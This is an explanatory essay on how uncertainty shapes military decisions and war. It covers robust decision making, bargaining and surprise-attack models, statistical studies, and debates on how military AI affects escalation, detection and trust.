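Robust decision making is a way to choose among plans without first agreeing on the most likely future. RAND researchers developed it from the ideas in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts it with conventional analysis, which uses models and data to describe a best-estimate future. In robust decision making, analysts start with a list of policies and a model of how each would turn out. They run the model hundreds or thousands of times with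 different assumptions, each run representing one possible future. They then search the results for the conditions in which each policy fails, revise the policies to deal with those failures, and run the model again.

In an invented example, a navy is considering three policies for the software that defends its ships, and its analysts have scored each policy in three futures. In the first the AI is reliable, in the second the enemy deceives it, and in the third the enemy reacts much faster than expected.

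| Policy | AI reliable | AI deceived | Enemy much faster | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 10 | −20 | 8 | 25 |
| Staged use with human checks | 7 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| No AI | 2 | 5 | −10 | 18 |

Regret is the difference between a policy's score and the best score available in the same future. If the enemy deceives the AI, having no AI is the best policy and scores 5. Full automation scores −20, so its regret is 25. Staged use has regrets of only 3, 1 and 3 across the three futures, although it is not the best policy in any of them. It is the most robust policy by this measure, and also the only one that never scores below zero.

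The navy's analysts would next look at the cases where staged use does worse because human checks take time, which are those where the AI is reliable or the enemy is fast. They might revise the policy to let the software fire without permission at incoming missiles but not at ships or aircraft. They would then have to test the revised policy in the deception future, since an enemy could now try to fake a missile. Anyone can find a policy's weaknesses by eye when there are only three futures, but with thousands, analysts use statistical software to find the combinations of conditions in which it usually fails, such as many decoys together with operators who rarely override the machine.

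A critic might reply that the navy should just estimate the probabilities and choose the highest expected score. Suppose it puts the chance of a much faster enemy at 5% and the chance of deception at p, which leaves 0.95 − p for a reliable AI. The expected scores are

full automation: 10(0.95 − p) − 20p + 8(0.05) = 9.9 − 30p

staged use: 7(0.95 − p) + 4p + 5(0.05) = 6.9 − 3p

Full automation and staged use are equal when 27p = 3, so full automation is better only if the chance of deception is below about 11%. The 5% figure does not affect this comparison, because full automation beats staged use by three points in both of the futures without deception, however probability is split between them. Having no AI is the best choice only if deception is more than about 92% likely.

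This makes the forecasters' job easier, because they only need to judge whether the chance of deception is above or below 11%. People who disagree about the exact number may well agree on that. The calculation also shows that Taleb's objection to probability forecasts applies when the possible loss is very large. If a deceived AI could start a war, the score of −20 might be far too mild. At −200, the threshold falls from 11% to about 1.4%, and no forecaster has a record good enough for a navy to trust them to tell 1% from 2% for an event that has never happened. In that case, the size of the possible loss is a better reason to choose staged use than any estimate of its probability.

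### A study of munitions

Defence planners have tried the method on real problems, but not often. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied it to the mix of bombs and missiles to stock for American aircraft. The problem suits the method well because the Pentagon has to buy munitions years before it knows whom it will fight, and a stock that is ideal for one war can be wrong for another. For example, an expensive long-range missile is valuable against an enemy with strong air defences but a waste of money against one without them. A planner who optimises for a single expected war will therefore tend to buy too much of one kind of munition.

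RAND describes the study as a "proof-of-concept demonstration" and says that the method could help planners make more robust plans. Neither statement suggests that the Pentagon bought a different mix of bombs as a result. Three years later, *Air Force Capability Development Planning* (Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues, 2019) recommended robust decision making to a new Air Force planning organisation as a guide to investment. The defence evidence therefore consists of a demonstration and a recommendation, both from RAND, which developed the method.

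Water managers have more experience with this kind of planning. In a study of the Colorado River published in 2012, the US Bureau of Reclamation used robust decision making to test plans for the region against many combinations of river flow and water demand up to 2060. The study found conditions under which the existing system would fail and compared ways to prevent this. Military planners face an added difficulty, because an adversary can study their plan and look for its weak points.

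### Who chooses the futures, and who pays for slack

An enemy does study the plan, but the invented navy's table assumes that the navy's choice doesn't affect the probabilities of the three futures. Full automation would give the enemy more reason to work on deceiving the software, because a successful trick would no longer have to get past a person. If the chance of deception is 5% under both options, full automation has the higher expected score, 8.4 against 6.75 for staged use. If the enemy's response raises that chance to 15% under full automation, its score falls to 5.4, while staged use stays at 6.75. Analysts can include such responses in their model if they think of them, or they can have a person like Van Riper play the enemy and see what happens.

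The analyst also chooses which futures to consider, and that choice can decide the result. If the analyst leaves out deception, full automation scores best in every remaining future. If the analyst keeps deception and adds a plausible fourth future, the recommendation can reverse. In this fourth future, the enemy deceives the AI, and the human checkers believe the AI because of automation bias. If full automation again scores −20, staged use −15 and no AI 5, their largest regrets become 25, 20 and 18, and having no AI becomes the most robust policy.

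Defenders of robust decision making reply that every planning method has this weakness and that theirs makes it visible. A general who disagrees with the table can add a column and see whether the answer changes, which is not possible with a plan that rests on an unstated best guess. Computers can also test combinations of assumptions that no one would bother to write a story about. These points are sound, but a model can only recombine the mechanisms that someone has put into it. A stock market model that left out trading programs reacting to each other could have run a million times without producing the flash crash of 2010. Novelists and opposing players may be more useful here than computing power, because they can suggest a mechanism that the model lacks.

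The other common objection is that slack costs money. Human checks need trained crews, a second supplier needs a second contract, and some munitions in a varied stock will expire unused. The invented navy loses three points through staged use in every year that the AI works properly, and it gets nothing in return if the enemy never deceives the software. An official defending a budget will find it easier to ask for a weapon against a specific threat than for spare capacity against threats nobody has identified. The failure to connect Long View to the Coast Guard's budget suggests that requests for spare capacity are likely to fail.

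The reply is that planners can at least calculate what a robust plan gives up in exchange for protection. Giving up three points a year is worthwhile if the chance of deception is above 11%, and too much if the chance is far below that and the loss is no worse than the table assumes. Some precautions also cost very little, such as keeping an old model installed or practising a few times a year with the software switched off. A second fleet of crewed ships, in case the automated one fails, would cost billions, and no navy could afford a precaution of that size against every danger on its list.

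## Formal models of how uncertainty affects the choice of war

Planning for several futures protects a military against some of its own mistakes, but whether a dispute becomes a war depends on the choices of two governments, each uncertain about the other. Economists and political scientists have built simple mathematical models of those choices. Uncertainty causes war in some models and prevents it in others, depending on what the governments don't know and how they react to that uncertainty.

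### The bargaining model

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why two sides ever fight, since war is costly and both would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement it ends in. A good explanation of war has to include what stopped them from agreeing.

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as a strip of territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the fighting costs each side 0.1. A can expect p − 0.1 from a war, and B can expect 1 − p − 0.1. B would rather give A any share up to p + 0.1 than fight, so every share for A between p − 0.1 and p + 0.1 is better than war for both. Costs here are relative to the value of the prize, so a state that cares little about the territory has high costs even if few of its soldiers would die.

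Fearon needs three assumptions for this result. First, p has a true value, even if nobody knows it. Second, neither side prefers to gamble, so each considers half the prize for certain at least as good as an even chance of all or nothing. Third, the sides can divide the prize. Fearon thinks they usually can, because a government can add money or concessions on other issues to a deal.

The deals available depend on what each side believes about A's chance of winning:

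| Beliefs about A's chance of winning | A demands at least | B concedes at most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both estimate 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.65 | A deal exists |
| A estimates 0.7, B estimates 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | War |
| Both know only that it is 0.4 to 0.7, and plan for the worst | 0.3 | 0.8 | A deal exists |
| Both know only that it is 0.4 to 0.7, and hope for the best | 0.6 | 0.5 | War |

In the first case, the same deals are available however unsure the two sides are, whether they have studied a hundred similar wars or think p is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.9, which also averages 0.55. If the governments dislike risk, more deals are available. In the second case, both sides are confident, and they fight because their estimates differ by 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 that a war would cost them together. If fighting cost each side 0.2 instead, A would accept 0.5, B would concede 0.6,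 and they could settle despite the disagreement.

The last two cases involve deep uncertainty, since neither side can say which values between 0.4 and 0.7 are more likely. If both plan for the worst, A assumes that its chance is 0.4 and would accept as little as 0.3, while B assumes that A's chance is 0.7 and would concede up to 0.8. If both hope for the best instead, they behave exactly like the two confident states in the second case.

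Most governments are probably somewhere in between. Let w be the weight that each side puts on its best case, with the rest on its worst, and let D be the distance between the highest and lowest possible values of p. The width of the bargaining range is then

0.2 + D(1 − 2w)

More uncertainty widens the range if w is below one half and narrows it if w is above one half. With D at 0.3, the range disappears only when both sides put more than five-sixths of the weight on their best case; with D at 0.8, the threshold falls to five-eighths. In this model, uncertainty therefore magnifies the effect of the governments' caution or optimism.

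But a cautious state can get a worse deal when its opponent is optimistic. If A assumes the worst case and B assumes the best, they can still settle, but A's share will be between 0.3 and 0.5. If both were cautious, they could settle on as much as 0.8 for A. Each government therefore has a reason to appear less cautious than it is. If both do so convincingly, they may miss a deal that both would have accepted.

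*Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* applies worst-case reasoning to Taiwan. The United States has long avoided saying whether it would defend the island. Refusing outright would invite a Chinese attack, but clearly promising to defend it would encourage Taiwan to spend less on its own defence. In the paper's model, deterrence is strongest when the American position is ambiguous in Daniel Ellsberg's sense, meaning that the odds are unknown. Ellsberg argued that people dislike such bets. China and Taiwan each assume the worst, so China acts as if the United States would fight and Taiwan acts as if it would not. The result depends on this pessimism, because a Chinese leader who hoped for the best would expect the United States to stay out.

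### Why both sides might be optimistic

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two states disagree about their relative strength. The second case in the table is an example of this explanation, known as mutual optimism. Fearon asks how sensible governments could disagree so much. Leaders may believe their own propaganda, or analysts may reach different conclusions because modern war is too complicated to predict. If both governments were fully rational, however, only private information could explain the disagreement, because rational people with the same evidence should reach the same estimate.

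Even private information may not be enough to explain war, because a state that sees its enemy ready to fight should suspect that the enemy knows something it doesn't, and become less confident itself. *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis* (American Journal of Political Science, 2020) describes this objection, which Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay developed in 2007, and the long dispute that followed. Their argument works best if war requires both sides to choose it, since the choice then reveals each side's confidence in time for the other to reconsider. Critics answered that one state can start a war alone.

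The 1904 war between Japan and Russia shows how such a disagreement can last. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. According to Fearon, Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces than Russia had about Japan's, and knew how far its own largely untested army had improved. Russia refused to compromise because it did not think Japan was strong enough to attack. Japan could not correct this by telling the Russians how strong it was, because they would have had no reason to believe it, and evidence good enough to convince them might have helped them prepare. An army whose advantage lies in its software would have the same difficulty, because an enemy that understands the software can look for ways to fool it.

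States also lie about how willing they are to fight. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings changed little. In Fearon's model, words alone change nothing, because a state that would give in has an incentive to make the same threats as a state that would fight. States can try to reduce this uncertainty through expensive actions such as mobilising troops, but these are more convincing than words partly because they make war more likely.

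### Shared ignorance and private knowledge

Two governments that are equally ignorant of p can settle, as the first case shows. Settling is harder when one knows something the other doesn't. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (Taylor 2024) models a government dividing resources with an opposing group whose military power is uncertain. The government prefers a division that guarantees peace if it is only slightly unsure of the group's power, but is willing to risk war if it is very unsure.

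An example with invented numbers shows why. The group's chance of winning is either 0.5 + s or 0.5 − s, and only the group knows which. The government considers the two equally likely, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting again. To be certain of peace, the government must offer 0.4 + s, enough to satisfy a strong group, and it keeps 0.6 − s. If it instead offers 0.4 − s, only a weak group will accept. Half the time the government then keeps 0.6 + s, and half the time it fights a strong group for an expected 0.4 − s, which averages 0.5 whatever the value of s.

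Guaranteeing peace is therefore better as long as s is below 0.1. If s is 0.05, the government keeps 0.55 and there is no war. If s is 0.2, guaranteeing peace would leave it with only 0.4, so it makes the low offer and there is an even chance of war. The government is unbiased and knows the odds. It takes the risk because satisfying the strongest possible opponent would mean conceding too much.

The effect of secrecy also depends on what is secret. In a 2011 paper, Fey and Ramsay found that uncertainty about the other side's costs may be relatively harmless in peace negotiations, while uncertainty about its strength makes peace much harder to guarantee. Suppose everyone agrees that A would win half the time, and only the costs are secret. An even split is then better than war for both sides, whatever their costs, because every war costs something. If strength is secret, there may be no single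 split that satisfies both a strong A and a strong B. Uncertainty about costs can still lead to war, as Fearon shows, if one side demands more than the other is certain to accept, hoping it will give in. But secret weapons and software affect who would win, so they mostly create the more dangerous kind of uncertainty.

States can also go to war when there is no uncertainty. Powell (2006) showed that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war because a state that is growing stronger cannot commit to keep offering generous terms. Suppose the prize yields 1 a year for ten years, a war does damage worth 1 to each side, and A's chance of winning will rise from 0.5 this year to 0.9 next year. B can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 from fighting now. Fighting next year would give it only 0.1 × 9 − 1 = −0.1, so if B waits, A will be able to take everything from then on. Even if A gives up the whole of the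 first year's yield, B gets only 1, so B attacks now, although both sides know every number. A new weapon could cause a war in this way even if everyone understood it.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Almost any deal is better than a nuclear war. If the two sides' combined losses from fighting would exceed the value of everything they are fighting over, there is a settlement that both prefer to war, even when each is certain it would win. The main danger in that case is that a state attacks because it thinks it is about to be attacked.

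In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling compared the problem of surprise attack to that of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other may be thinking the same. Schelling asked whether such fears could build on each other even if both people were calculating rationally.

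Suppose a state loses 100 if it is struck first, 60 if it strikes first, because the enemy can still hit back with some of its weapons, and nothing if there is peace. If the state thinks an attack is coming with probability q, its expected loss from waiting is 100q, so it strikes once q is above 60%. That threshold depends on how well the enemy's weapons would survive. If the enemy's missiles are on submarines that nobody can find, the state might lose 95 by striking first, and it will wait unless it is more than 95% sure an attack is coming. If a first strike could destroy nearly all of the missiles, the state might lose only 20, and it would strike if it thought the chance of an attack was just over 20%. A state can therefore become safer by making its enemy's weapons harder to destroy, which is why Schelling thought the richer side might sensibly pay to improve the other's warning system.

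Schelling (1980; first published 1960) found in *The Strategy of Conflict* that fear does not build up gradually between two calculating players. In his model, each side has some probability of attacking by mistake or irrationally, and both sides know both probabilities. With the costs above, suppose each probability is 20%. Neither side has enough reason to strike, and each knows this about the other, so the fear goes no further. If one side's probability rises to 61%, the other strikes, and the first, expecting this, strikes too. The fear of being attacked therefore either has no effect or makes war certain. This conclusion depends on the probabilities being public. Two states that have to guess each other's error rates and thresholds have no such clear cutoff to rely on.

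Fears build on each other when the two sides depend on imperfect warning systems. In Schelling's model, a warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane, and a setting that makes one error rarer makes the other more common. A state that becomes more afraid of attack will usually act on weaker evidence. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its enemy a reason to act on weaker evidence too. If each side's chance of a mistaken attack is 1% plus half of the other side's chance, both chances end up at 2%. If the fraction is nine-tenths instead of half, both end up at 10%, and if each side adds the other's full chance, both keep rising.

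Both sides would be better off with less sensitive systems, but Schelling saw that an agreement to adopt them would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count radars but can't see how long an officer intends to wait before deciding an alarm is real. The problem is at least as bad with software, because an engineer can change an alarm threshold in seconds.

### How much to believe an alarm

Sixty percent sounds like a threshold that a good warning system would often reach, but it usually would not. Suppose a system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 1% of checks when there is no attack, and that an attack is under way in one check out of 10,000. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real:

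P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098

In a million checks there would be 100 attacks. The system would detect 99 of them and give 9,999 false alarms. Only about 1% of its alarms would be real, so an officer who takes "99% accurate" to mean that an alarm is 99% likely to be real overestimates the chance of an attack by a factor of about a hundred. Petrov's decision in 1983 to report a malfunction was consistent with this arithmetic.

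The probability of an attack after an alarm depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. An alarm raises a prior probability of one in 100,000 to about 0.1%, and one in a hundred to 50%. If the prior was about 1.5%, the alarm raises the probability past the 60% threshold. During a crisis, a government might easily think an attack 1.5% likely, so the same alarm could justify a first strike that would have been absurd a month earlier. Two competent officers could disagree about the prior by a factor of a hundred, with no past attacks to settle the disagreement.

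A second sensor helps if its errors have different causes from the first sensor's. Two independent alarms raise the probability of an attack from one in 10,000 to about 50%, and three raise it to 99%. But if sunlight on clouds can fool both sensors, the second alarm adds almost no evidence. The false-alarm rate may also be higher than 1% in a crisis, because tests are unlikely to have covered those conditions.

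The surest protection against war through a false alarm is not having to decide quickly. Schelling argues in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that the most important requirement is a force that can survive an attack, which would also reduce the danger of such a war. A government with that kind of force can wait to see whether anything explodes before deciding how to respond.

### When uncertainty deters

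The risk of losing control makes a crisis dangerous, but it can also discourage states from starting one. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government can't credibly threaten to destroy itself over a small island, but it can act in ways that might lead to a war nobody wants, such as sending ships into a crowded strait. Schelling illustrates this with two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to tip the boat over unless the other rows, the other won't believe it. Rocking the boat is more persuasive, because it might tip over even if neither of them wants it to.

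Suppose the island is worth 2 to an attacker and 5 to its defender, and that either of them would lose 100 in an all-out war. The defender would never choose all-out war to keep the island. But a 3% risk of war carries an expected loss of 3, which is more than the island is worth to the attacker and less than it is worth to the defender. Any risk between 2% and 5% deters the attacker and is one the defender is willing to run.

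This works only if the attacker notices the risk and can end it by backing down. The uncertainty also has to be about events that neither side fully controls, such as accidents and misunderstandings. If the attacker is unsure only about whether the defender will choose to fight, it may guess that the defender will prefer not to. The risk also builds up if neither side gives way, so that a 1% risk each week becomes a 41% chance of war over a year.

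Deep uncertainty makes brinkmanship much less reliable, because people are deterred by the risk they perceive, which may differ greatly from the actual risk of war. If the actual risk is 3% and both sides believe it is 0.3%, the attacker goes ahead and both face ten times the risk they think they have accepted. Schelling pointed out that surviving one such crisis does not show that the next is safe.

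Uncertainty about weapons can deter too. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) modelled a small power that may have weapons of mass destruction and refuses inspections. Suppose a big power would gain 10 by attacking an unarmed country and lose 30 by attacking an armed one. The big power will hold back if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the weapons exist. The small power can therefore protect itself without building weapons, and Baliga and Sjöström found that ambiguity reduces its incentive to arm.

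They also found that ambiguity hides information and can lead to serious mistakes. The example above assumes that the big power's worst outcome is fighting an armed enemy. If it is more afraid of letting the enemy build up its arsenal, suspicion becomes a reason to attack. Iraq refused full cooperation with weapons inspectors for years, partly to keep Iran unsure what weapons it had, and the United States invaded in 2003 to remove weapons that turned out not to exist.

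### Statistical tests

In the models, uncertainty can make war more or less likely, so political scientists have looked for its average effect in the historical record. The most direct test is Bas and Schub's *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset* (2016). They expected uncertainty to make states more careful, mainly because other countries may join a war and change who wins.

Earlier studies often used the balance of strength between two states as a proxy for uncertainty, on the assumption that a war between equals is hardest to predict. Bas and Schub's measure also includes the strength of other states that might join. Suppose A and B each have a strength of 10 and a third state has 8. A's side has 64% of the total strength if the third state joins A, and 36% if it joins B. If A's strength is 90 instead, those shares are 91% and 83%. The war is then much easier to predict,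 and A would risk less by starting it.

The researchers then compared this measure with data on militarised disputes between states, allowing for shared borders, alliances, rivalry and types of government. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) reports that when uncertainty across the international system rose from a low level (the 10th percentile) to a high one (the 90th), the probability of conflict fell from 15.6% to 9.7%, and the expected number of new conflicts a year fell from about 11 to less than one. When the researchers counted only states in the same region, the yearly number fell to about a quarter, but the effect on the probability of conflict was not statistically significant in some versions of the test.

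These results are good evidence that uncertainty does not always make conflict more likely, but the size of the effect is much less certain. The probability of conflict fell by 38% and the yearly count by more than 90%, which suggests that the estimate depends heavily on the choice of statistical model. The yearly figure also comes from comparing whole periods of history, and periods with several equally strong powers differ from others in many ways. The dispute data include threats and shows of force as well as fighting, and a factor that prevents minor confrontations may not prevent major wars.

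Bas and Schub also measured only one kind of uncertainty. They calculated it from the distribution of military strength, which all governments can see, so it is closest to the shared ignorance in the first and third cases of the table. Their measure doesn't show whether two governments disagreed about who would win or whether one was hiding something, the situations in which the bargaining model predicts war. It would not include any uncertainty about a rival's secret software.

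Schub's *Are You Certain?* argues that when leaders and their advisers are certain about an opponent's military, war becomes less likely if the evidence justifies their certainty, but can become more likely if it does not. To test this, Schub measured how certain American officials sounded in declassified documents about Cold War crises. Unjustified certainty was most common when the officials who ran diplomacy had no part in the estimates, and when leaders had no combat experience. This fits the second case in the table, where two confident governments fight although two that admitted their ignorance could have settled. But the documents come from one country in one period, and a researcher has to judge afterwards how much certainty the evidence justified.

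Such tests may also have a limit. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), Erik Gartzke argued that if states fight because of things they cannot observe about each other, researchers cannot observe those things beforehand either. Any signs of a coming war that a statistician could see would also be visible to the two governments, who could use them to reach a deal. Statistics can still show that some conditions make war more common on average, but not which crises will end in war. The more a crisis depends on secret capabilities, the less useful those averages are for understanding it.

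## Theories of how AI changes uncertainty between armed states

Governments keep most of their military software secret, so past crises are a poor guide to how it will affect the next one. Strategists have instead tried to reason out how AI might change what armed states know, or think they know, about each other. Most expect trouble, which could come from machines that fight faster than people can follow, from people who trust software too much or too little, or from software that makes a guess look like knowledge. But in one theory, AI will help prevent nuclear war because it will be better at hiding weapons than at finding them.

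### Flash war

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further orders. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, imagine a severe crisis in which two countries have swarms of such weapons close to each other. Each side's software has a fraction of a second to detect an attack, since the side that waits may lose its swarm. The software could mistake sunlight on metal for a rocket flame, or a malfunctioning drone's swerve for an attack. One swarm fires, the other fires back, and a war has started before any officer has made a decision. Other writers call this a "flash war", after the stock market "flash crash" of 2010.

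Altmann and Sauer draw an analogy to a 2011 case on Amazon, in which two booksellers used programs that priced an out-of-print biology textbook according to each other's price. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each full round therefore multiplied the price by about 1.27. At roughly one round a day, the price grew about tenfold every ten days, and it reached $23.7 million before a seller stepped in. Neither rule was dangerous alone. If the second program had used a factor of 0.99, both prices would have drifted down.

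Suppose two drone swarms return each other's fire in the same way, but each round takes one second instead of one day. The fighting would grow tenfold every ten seconds, and both sides would run out of drones before a commander had finished reading the first report. If each round instead multiplied the fighting by 0.9, the fighting would die out. A government can choose how strongly its own weapons respond, but not how strongly its rival's do, so it can't know in advance whether each round will multiply the fighting by more or less than one.

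Militaries might accept this risk because they fear being slower than their rivals. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal decisions only where events move faster than people can react, as in cyber warfare. He added that a competitor more willing to trust machines might force the country to reconsider. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that navies have had automatic modes for shooting down missiles since at least the 1980s. He expects this small area of machine control to grow over several decades until it covers whole fronts.

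Some Chinese scholars call the end point a "battlefield singularity". The analyst Elsa Kania reported in 2017 that Chen Hanghui, of the Chinese army's command college, expected combat to become too fast for the human brain to follow, forcing people to hand most decisions to machines. Chen's expectation is close to Scharre's, which matters because a side that believes the other will automate has a reason to automate first.

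Scharre also argues that people can follow vague orders that machines can't. A captain told to "defend yourself, but don't start a war" will use judgment about what that means. Erica Lonergan (2025) explains in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that a deterrent threat works only if the enemy believes it will be spared if it holds back. Weapons that respond too fast for anyone to call them off weaken that belief, even though they make the threat itself more credible.

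Michael Horowitz replies in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that leaders want to control how a conflict escalates, so they have good reason not to give up that control. Nuclear powers already have plans for losing a conventional war, and a faster defeat need not push them into anything new. AI could also slow a crisis down by giving leaders more time to decide. If a missile takes ten minutes to arrive and a staff needs eight to confirm the launch, the president has two minutes to decide. Software that confirms the launch in two minutes would leave the president eight minutes.

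This reply is stronger for long-range missiles than for drones. AI can't make a ballistic missile arrive sooner, so quicker analysis gives people more time to think. When two swarms are a few hundred metres apart, or one program is attacking another over a network, most of the delay is decision time, and the side that removes it gains an advantage. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan are in between, because short missile flight times already leave their leaders little time to decide, as SIPRI points out.

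Horowitz has conceded part of this. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* reports his warning that conventional autonomous weapons could pose a large risk to stability in a crisis. A government that fears losing a war fought at machine speed might automate its own first strike. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law doubts that keeping people involved would be enough, arguing that it may only delay escalation unless every side has a way to stop.

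The main weakness of the flash-war theory is that it requires both sides to have authorized their machines to attack. Software that may only shoot down incoming drones stops when no more are coming. But that restriction is hard to maintain, because some defensive systems already fire back at wherever a shot came from. Altmann and Sauer also limit their argument to opponents who both have autonomous weapons, so wars in which only one side has them provide little evidence for or against the theory.

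They expect swarms to also encourage deliberate surprise attacks, since drones are cheap and hard to stop and don't risk the attacker's soldiers. That danger would exist even if both governments understood the weapons perfectly, so it isn't an effect of uncertainty.

### Deception against detection

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), retired US Air Force general Shanahan warns that states would lose confidence in their second-strike capability if AI could reliably locate mobile launchers and submarines.

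Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues the opposite in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). Armed forces have long expected computers to reveal everything on the battlefield, and have repeatedly been disappointed. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find, track and target anything moving on the earth's surface. Geist does not attribute the failure of such predictions to immature technology. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of the book, gives two deeper reasons.

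Some of the data an AI program receives will be wrong, and an enemy will have planted some of the errors. A program that combines thousands of reports needs a way to judge which ones to ignore. It can't safely learn this from the reports themselves, because the enemy may have faked some of them.

The other reason is that the calculation grows faster than the data. Suppose a satellite photographs ten identical launchers, then photographs them again an hour later, after they have moved. There are 3,628,800 ways to match the launchers in the first picture with those in the second. With a third picture, there are about 13 trillion ways to match them across all three. Computers can quickly find the best match between two pictures, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best match across three or more. Extra pictures rule out some of the possible matches, but they also add computation,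 and an answer that arrives after the launchers have moved again is useless.

The launchers' owner can deliberately make this harder with what Geist calls "fog-of-war machines". According to Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, these include faked radio signals, AI-generated images, and physical objects built to fool image-recognition software. The owner also has an advantage in testing, because it knows its own launchers and can try out decoys on them against simulated attacks, while the attacker has to guess what it will face. Geist therefore expects the techniques that might find a hidden submarine to be even better at hiding one.

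Even a little uncertainty is enough to keep an attacker from counting on destroying every launcher. If an attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each of 50 launchers, and the chances are independent, its chance of destroying all of them is 0.95^50, or about 8%. At 99% each, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one launcher survives to fire back. If the defender adds 150 decoys that look the same as real launchers, an attacker with 100 missiles that never miss can hit only half of the 200 objects, so an average of 25 real launchers survive.

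Chinese strategists have relied on this kind of doubt for decades. In a 2020 article in *International Security*, Wu Riqiang modelled American attacks on China's nuclear forces and found that China's ability to retaliate was far from assured. Wu concluded that Chinese leaders considered deterrence effective as long as an attacker could not be certain of destroying every weapon. If they still hold that standard, tracking would have to become almost perfect before it undermined their confidence. China's recent nuclear build-up suggests that the standard may be rising.

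Horowitz shares some of Geist's doubts for more practical reasons. An attacker has to send a launcher's position to a weapon, which then has to reach the launcher while it may still be moving. At 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher can be 13 kilometres away after 20 minutes. Watching submarines would take huge numbers of quiet underwater sensors with better batteries than exist now, even in narrow passages such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

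Lin admires the book but raises two problems with the argument from computing. The argument applies to the worst case, and real battlefields may be easier. An approximate answer can also be much quicker to calculate than an exact one, and may be good enough. If the approximation's assumptions hold, there is a guaranteed limit on how far it can be from the best answer. An enemy who discovers those assumptions will try to break them, but might not succeed in time.

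The arithmetic about launchers has a similar gap, because it assumes that the chance of finding each one is independent of the others. If an attacker breaks the code that all 50 use to report their positions, it may find every one of them. If breaking the code would reveal all 50, and the attacker had a 95% chance of breaking it but no other way to find them all, its chance of finding them all would be 95% instead of 8%. A country that wants to be safe in the world Geist describes therefore needs several unrelated ways to hide.

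A more serious objection is that uncertainty also affects defenders. The same faked signals that protect a launcher can confuse a warning system, and Shanahan worries that forged recordings of leaders could mislead governments in a crisis. Geist's theory also assumes that attackers know how little they can see. A president who is told that software has found all 50 launchers may believe it, and deterrence could fail even if most of the targets it found are decoys.

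### Trust that does not match the machine

Horowitz's own theory is about this gap between what software can do and what people think it can do. He divides the life of a technology into three stages, starting with an early period of automation bias. In the second stage, the "trust gap", accidents and disappointments have made people suspicious of a technology that has since improved. In the third, which he calls calibration, people have enough experience with the technology that their expectations match its performance.

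Suppose that 70% of the launches a warning program reports are real, but its operators believe the figure is 95%. They will relay alarms that they should have checked. Later, a better program is right 97% of the time, but after a false alarm the operators trust it only 80% of the time. They now lose minutes double-checking real attacks, or ignore the program when it correctly identifies an alarm as false. Horowitz's example of such a trust gap is the American Civil War, when Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles although faster breech-loading ones were ready to use. He thinks a small trust gap could be useful in missile warning as a safeguard against automation bias.

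Horowitz thinks the risk is greatest when AI improves at a moderate pace, because people are then enthusiastic enough to install software that still has serious faults. If AI improves very quickly, armies will install systems that mostly work, and if it improves very slowly, they won't install them at all. The Pentagon's aim of putting new models into service within 30 days of release looks like the middle case, at least outside its nuclear forces.

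Horowitz then predicts that states will take the most risks if they fear losing their nuclear weapons in a first strike, since a country confident it could retaliate has little reason to gamble on unproven software. A state with that fear may want a system that reacts instantly, or one that works after its leaders are dead. The Soviet Union built something like the second, called Perimeter. By most accounts, Perimeter passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the general staff, though experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in use.

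More recent cases fit the prediction loosely. The United States, whose submarines are hard to find, chose to put a crew aboard its B-21 bomber and declared in 2022 that a person would stay involved in every step critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia, which considers its conventional forces weaker, has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan could find automation tempting for the same reason. Dictators have another motive, because they may trust machines more than their own officers.

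Horowitz admits that the evidence hardly allows "a strong empirical claim, or even a weak one" about how better algorithms will affect nuclear stability. Using the examples as evidence also risks circular reasoning. Because nobody can observe a government's confidence directly, an analyst might infer that Russia feels insecure because it is building Poseidon, then cite Poseidon as evidence that insecure states automate. A fair test would need a separate measure of confidence, such as the share of a country's weapons that would probably survive an attack.

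His optimism about calibration depends on the system staying the same for long enough. If a military keeps replacing its models, operators may become overconfident again each time.

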